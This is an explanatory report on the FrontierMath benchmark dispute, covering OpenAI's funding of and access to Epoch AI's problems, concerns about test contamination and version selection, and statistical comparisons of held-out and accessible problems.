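Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without saying who had paid for it. Its agreement with OpenAI required it to get permission to name its funder. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch asked for permission before the announcement but got it only ahead of the o3 launch on 20 December. That day Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for "support in creating the benchmark", as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record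 with o3* reported. The line didn't mention ownership of the problems or access to them.

In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained online that Epoch had not told the mathematicians who wrote the problems about OpenAI's funding. Their non-disclosure agreements covered only the problems themselves. By the contractor's account, most of them believed that their work would stay private and that only Epoch would use it. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) described the reaction. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier. He thought Epoch should have pushed harder for openness, particularly with the mathematicians.

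The contract only partly explains why Epoch AI told contributors so little. In a clarification published later that month, Epoch conceded that it had always been free to tell them that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Many of them were never told. Epoch also disclosed that Nat Friedman had funded a pilot of the benchmark and that OpenAI had commissioned an additional, harder set of problems.

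### What OpenAI could see

In the footnote to its launch post, OpenAI said that it had "exclusive access to 237 out of 290 private questions". It also had the wording of the other 53, though most readers would take the footnote to mean that it had never seen them. When Epoch AI reported on GPT-5.4 in 2026, it said that OpenAI had all 290 problems and the solutions to 237. The two statements agree only if OpenAI was counting just the problems that came with solutions.

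| Set | Private problems | Problems OpenAI has | Solutions OpenAI has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

Epoch AI has also given the number of solutions as 247, which includes the ten public problems. The held-out set for Tiers 1–3 is the 53 problems whose solutions Epoch withholds. The held-out set for Tier 4 is stricter, because Epoch withholds 20 of that tier's problems entirely.

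The economist Paul Romer thought the weaker kind of held-out set was worthless. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he argued that if Epoch can find mathematicians to solve the problems, OpenAI can pay other mathematicians to solve them too, or pay the people who wrote the problems. OpenAI could do this at a small cost for a company of its size, but it would be a deliberate fraud involving a number of outside mathematicians, and Romer offered no evidence of one. The held-out set works much better against accidents, such as a file of solutions ending up in the training data.

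### Training on the problems

OpenAI's access to the problems raised the worry that its models could have been trained on them. Besiroglu said that Epoch and OpenAI had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not use the materials for training. Several people urged Epoch to get this in writing. One contributor replied that a written promise wouldn't be very reassuring either, because it was unclear how anyone would check it. The contributor added that developers often train on test data without noticing.

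A company can also train on a problem less directly. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, told Meyer's magazine, Fortune, that OpenAI should disclose whether it had trained "directly or indirectly" on the problems and whether it had used data augmentation (making new training examples out of existing ones). Meyer had asked OpenAI whether it used its access when training o3, but had received no reply by the time he published. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said on Twitter that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all.

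Glazer, of Epoch, said that in his personal opinion o3's 25% score was legitimate, OpenAI had not trained on the dataset, and it had no incentive to lie about its internal results. He added that Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on a held-out set. Epoch was still developing that set, although Besiroglu had written as if it already existed.

Romer thought Glazer was naive about the incentive to lie. He argued that a scientist caught lying loses a career, while a technology company competing for a whole market may need a lie to last only until it has an unbeatable lead. Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never let Glazer assess o3 independently. Epoch did test the released o3 in April, but it may not have been the version behind the 25% OpenAI reported.

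None of this settles what happened with ChatGPT agent. OpenAI had solutions to 237 of the problems, and the agent solved 142 problems at least once in 16 attempts. Even if all 142 were among the 237, it failed every attempt at the other 95. A model that had memorised the answer key would have done far better. ChatGPT agent could still have picked up a few dozen answers, or learned from problems that resembled the test.

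### Choosing between versions

OpenAI could also benefit from the problems without training on them. Developers make many versions of a model before releasing one, and if they keep the version that scores best on FrontierMath, the test has influenced the product. Besiroglu said the verbal agreement covered training, but he didn't say whether it also covered choosing between versions.

McAleese's denial that OpenAI had used FrontierMath to guide development covered only o1 and o3. It was easy to believe in January 2025, because OpenAI had received the problems only a few months before it announced o3. By the time OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it had been running models on FrontierMath for at least seven months. A contributor commented on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* in March 2025 that OpenAI was probably using the benchmark to guide development, at least indirectly, but gave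 no evidence.

Choosing the best-scoring of several versions would probably not have raised the published score much. Suppose OpenAI ran ten equally good versions once each on the 237 problems. If their results varied between attempts as much as the agent's did, the top version would score about 2.6 points above the average by luck alone. Most of that lead would disappear when OpenAI ran the chosen version another 16 times for the published score. The version would keep any real tendency to do better on these 237 problems than on others like them. Months of small decisions guided by the same problems could build up such a tendency, and nobody outside OpenAI can estimate how large it would be.

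The held-out problems are less exposed to this, because OpenAI can't grade a model on them without the solutions.

### An advantage over rivals

Owning a test helps a laboratory even if it never trains on the test or uses it to choose a model. OpenAI can measure its progress on research-level mathematics whenever it likes, and can compare a failed attempt with the solution to see where the model went wrong. Its rivals have only twelve public sample problems. Epoch AI may test their models and publish the results, but can't show them the private problems or answers without OpenAI's written permission. Romer compared OpenAI to a rich pupil who gets the exam questions early and arranges for plenty of help, while the other pupils first see them on the day of the exam.

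OpenAI's access to the problems matters little for the launch chart, which compares the agent with OpenAI's own o3 and o4-mini, but it matters more for comparisons between the agent's 27.4% and scores from Google or Anthropic models.

As of November 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* still lists OpenAI as having exclusive access to a subset of the benchmark. But for *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a later collection of unsolved problems, Epoch has committed to grant access uniformly and to no one exclusively. It charges a fee for the programs that check solutions to these problems.

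### What Epoch's grading covers

Epoch graded the answers OpenAI submitted, and they matched the stored answers often enough to average 27.4%. OpenAI therefore can't have miscounted or graded its own model generously, and it could not have graded the 53 held-out problems itself.

Outsiders have only OpenAI's description of the runs, including the tools and the token limit. OpenAI could in principle have made more than 16 attempts at each problem and submitted the best 16 complete runs. Running several batches of 16 and submitting the best batch would have raised the score only slightly, because the average of 16 runs varies by only about 0.4 points. The best of ten batches would beat a typical one by about 0.6 points.

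The logs matter more, because they would show whether any page the agent opened revealed an answer. OpenAI has shared similar records before. Glazer wrote in the comments on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that he was analysing the reasoning traces from o3-mini's high-scoring run. Epoch didn't mention any logs for the agent in its October 2025 analysis.

Epoch AI has run stricter tests of other developers' systems. Google commissioned it to evaluate Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which had no interface for automated testing. Epoch reported that four evaluators working for it typed all 350 problems into the Gemini app over several days. They saved every response and took screenshots to prove they had selected the right mode, and a second evaluator checked the screenshots. They also set Gemini not to store the conversations or use them for training.

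*AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a similar test of a system of AI agents for mathematicians. Epoch entered the Tier 4 problems and collected the answers itself, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them. The system solved 23 of the 48 problems. The developers had set no limit on the tokens it could use, which made the test more generous.

Epoch could have tested ChatGPT agent in the same way. At launch, OpenAI gave Pro subscribers 400 agent messages a month, enough for one account to attempt each of the 290 problems once. Repeating all 16 attempts at each problem would have taken that account nearly a year. Searches found no such rerun, no statement by Epoch about the agent's score from July 2025, and no breakdown of the score into held-out and other problems. Epoch may have made a statement on social media. It should be able to produce the breakdown,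 since it knows which problems the agent solved and which were held out.

### What a held-out comparison can detect

If OpenAI's access to solutions had raised the agent's score, the agent should have done better on the 237 problems than on the 53. The difficulty is that 53 is a small number. If the two sets are equally hard and the agent's success rate is 27.4% on both, the standard error of the difference is

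√(0.274 × 0.726 × (1/237 + 1/53)) ≈ 6.8 points

The 95% margin is 1.96 times this, or about 13 points either way. Averaging over 16 attempts would bring it down to about 11.

To reach the 13-point margin, the agent would have had to score about 30% on the 237 problems and 17% on the held-out ones. If 17% was its true ability, access to the solutions would have added more than 10 points to the published score, and the comparison would barely have detected it. The true gap would have to be just under 20 points for an 80% chance of detection. The comparison can therefore reveal gross cheating but would usually miss an advantage of 5 points. Enlarging the held-out set to half of the 290 problems would only reduce the margin to about 10 points.

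According to a note in Epoch AI's report on Deep Think, Epoch had not observed statistically significant differences between OpenAI models' performance on held-out problems and on the others. The note doesn't name the models, so they may not include ChatGPT agent.

The faulty problems that Epoch found in 2026 could be a sharper test, because a model would rarely match a wrong stored answer it hadn't seen. If the agent matched wrong answers often among the 237 problems but hardly ever among the 53, that would be hard to explain unless it had seen some of the stored answers.

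### Later models on the held-out problems

Epoch has published breakdowns for several later OpenAI models, all on the original version of the benchmark.

| Model | Set | OpenAI has the solutions | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

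On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems that OpenAI had never seen. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* concluded from GPT-5.2 Pro's result that there was "no evidence of over-fitting", meaning no sign that the model had adapted to the particular problems OpenAI held. That conclusion is fair, but the gap is oddly large. If the two sets are equally hard, the probability of a result this lopsided is about 3% by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts. For GPT-5.4 Pro it is about 7%, in line with Epoch AI's statement that the difference isn't significant. The models tend to solve the same problems, so their results are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

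The most likely explanation is that the 20 held-out problems happen to be easier. An easier held-out set could hide some over-fitting, because a model with an unfair advantage on the harder set might still score lower on it. Epoch could correct for this by looking at models from other developers, who had no access to either set. If those models show the same gap as OpenAI's, the cause is the difference in difficulty.

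GPT-5.4 Pro's result on Tiers 1–3 is the closest to the agent's case, since it comes from the same 290 problems. Its 10-point gap runs the other way, as one would expect if access to solutions had helped. But at a score of 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 15 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.
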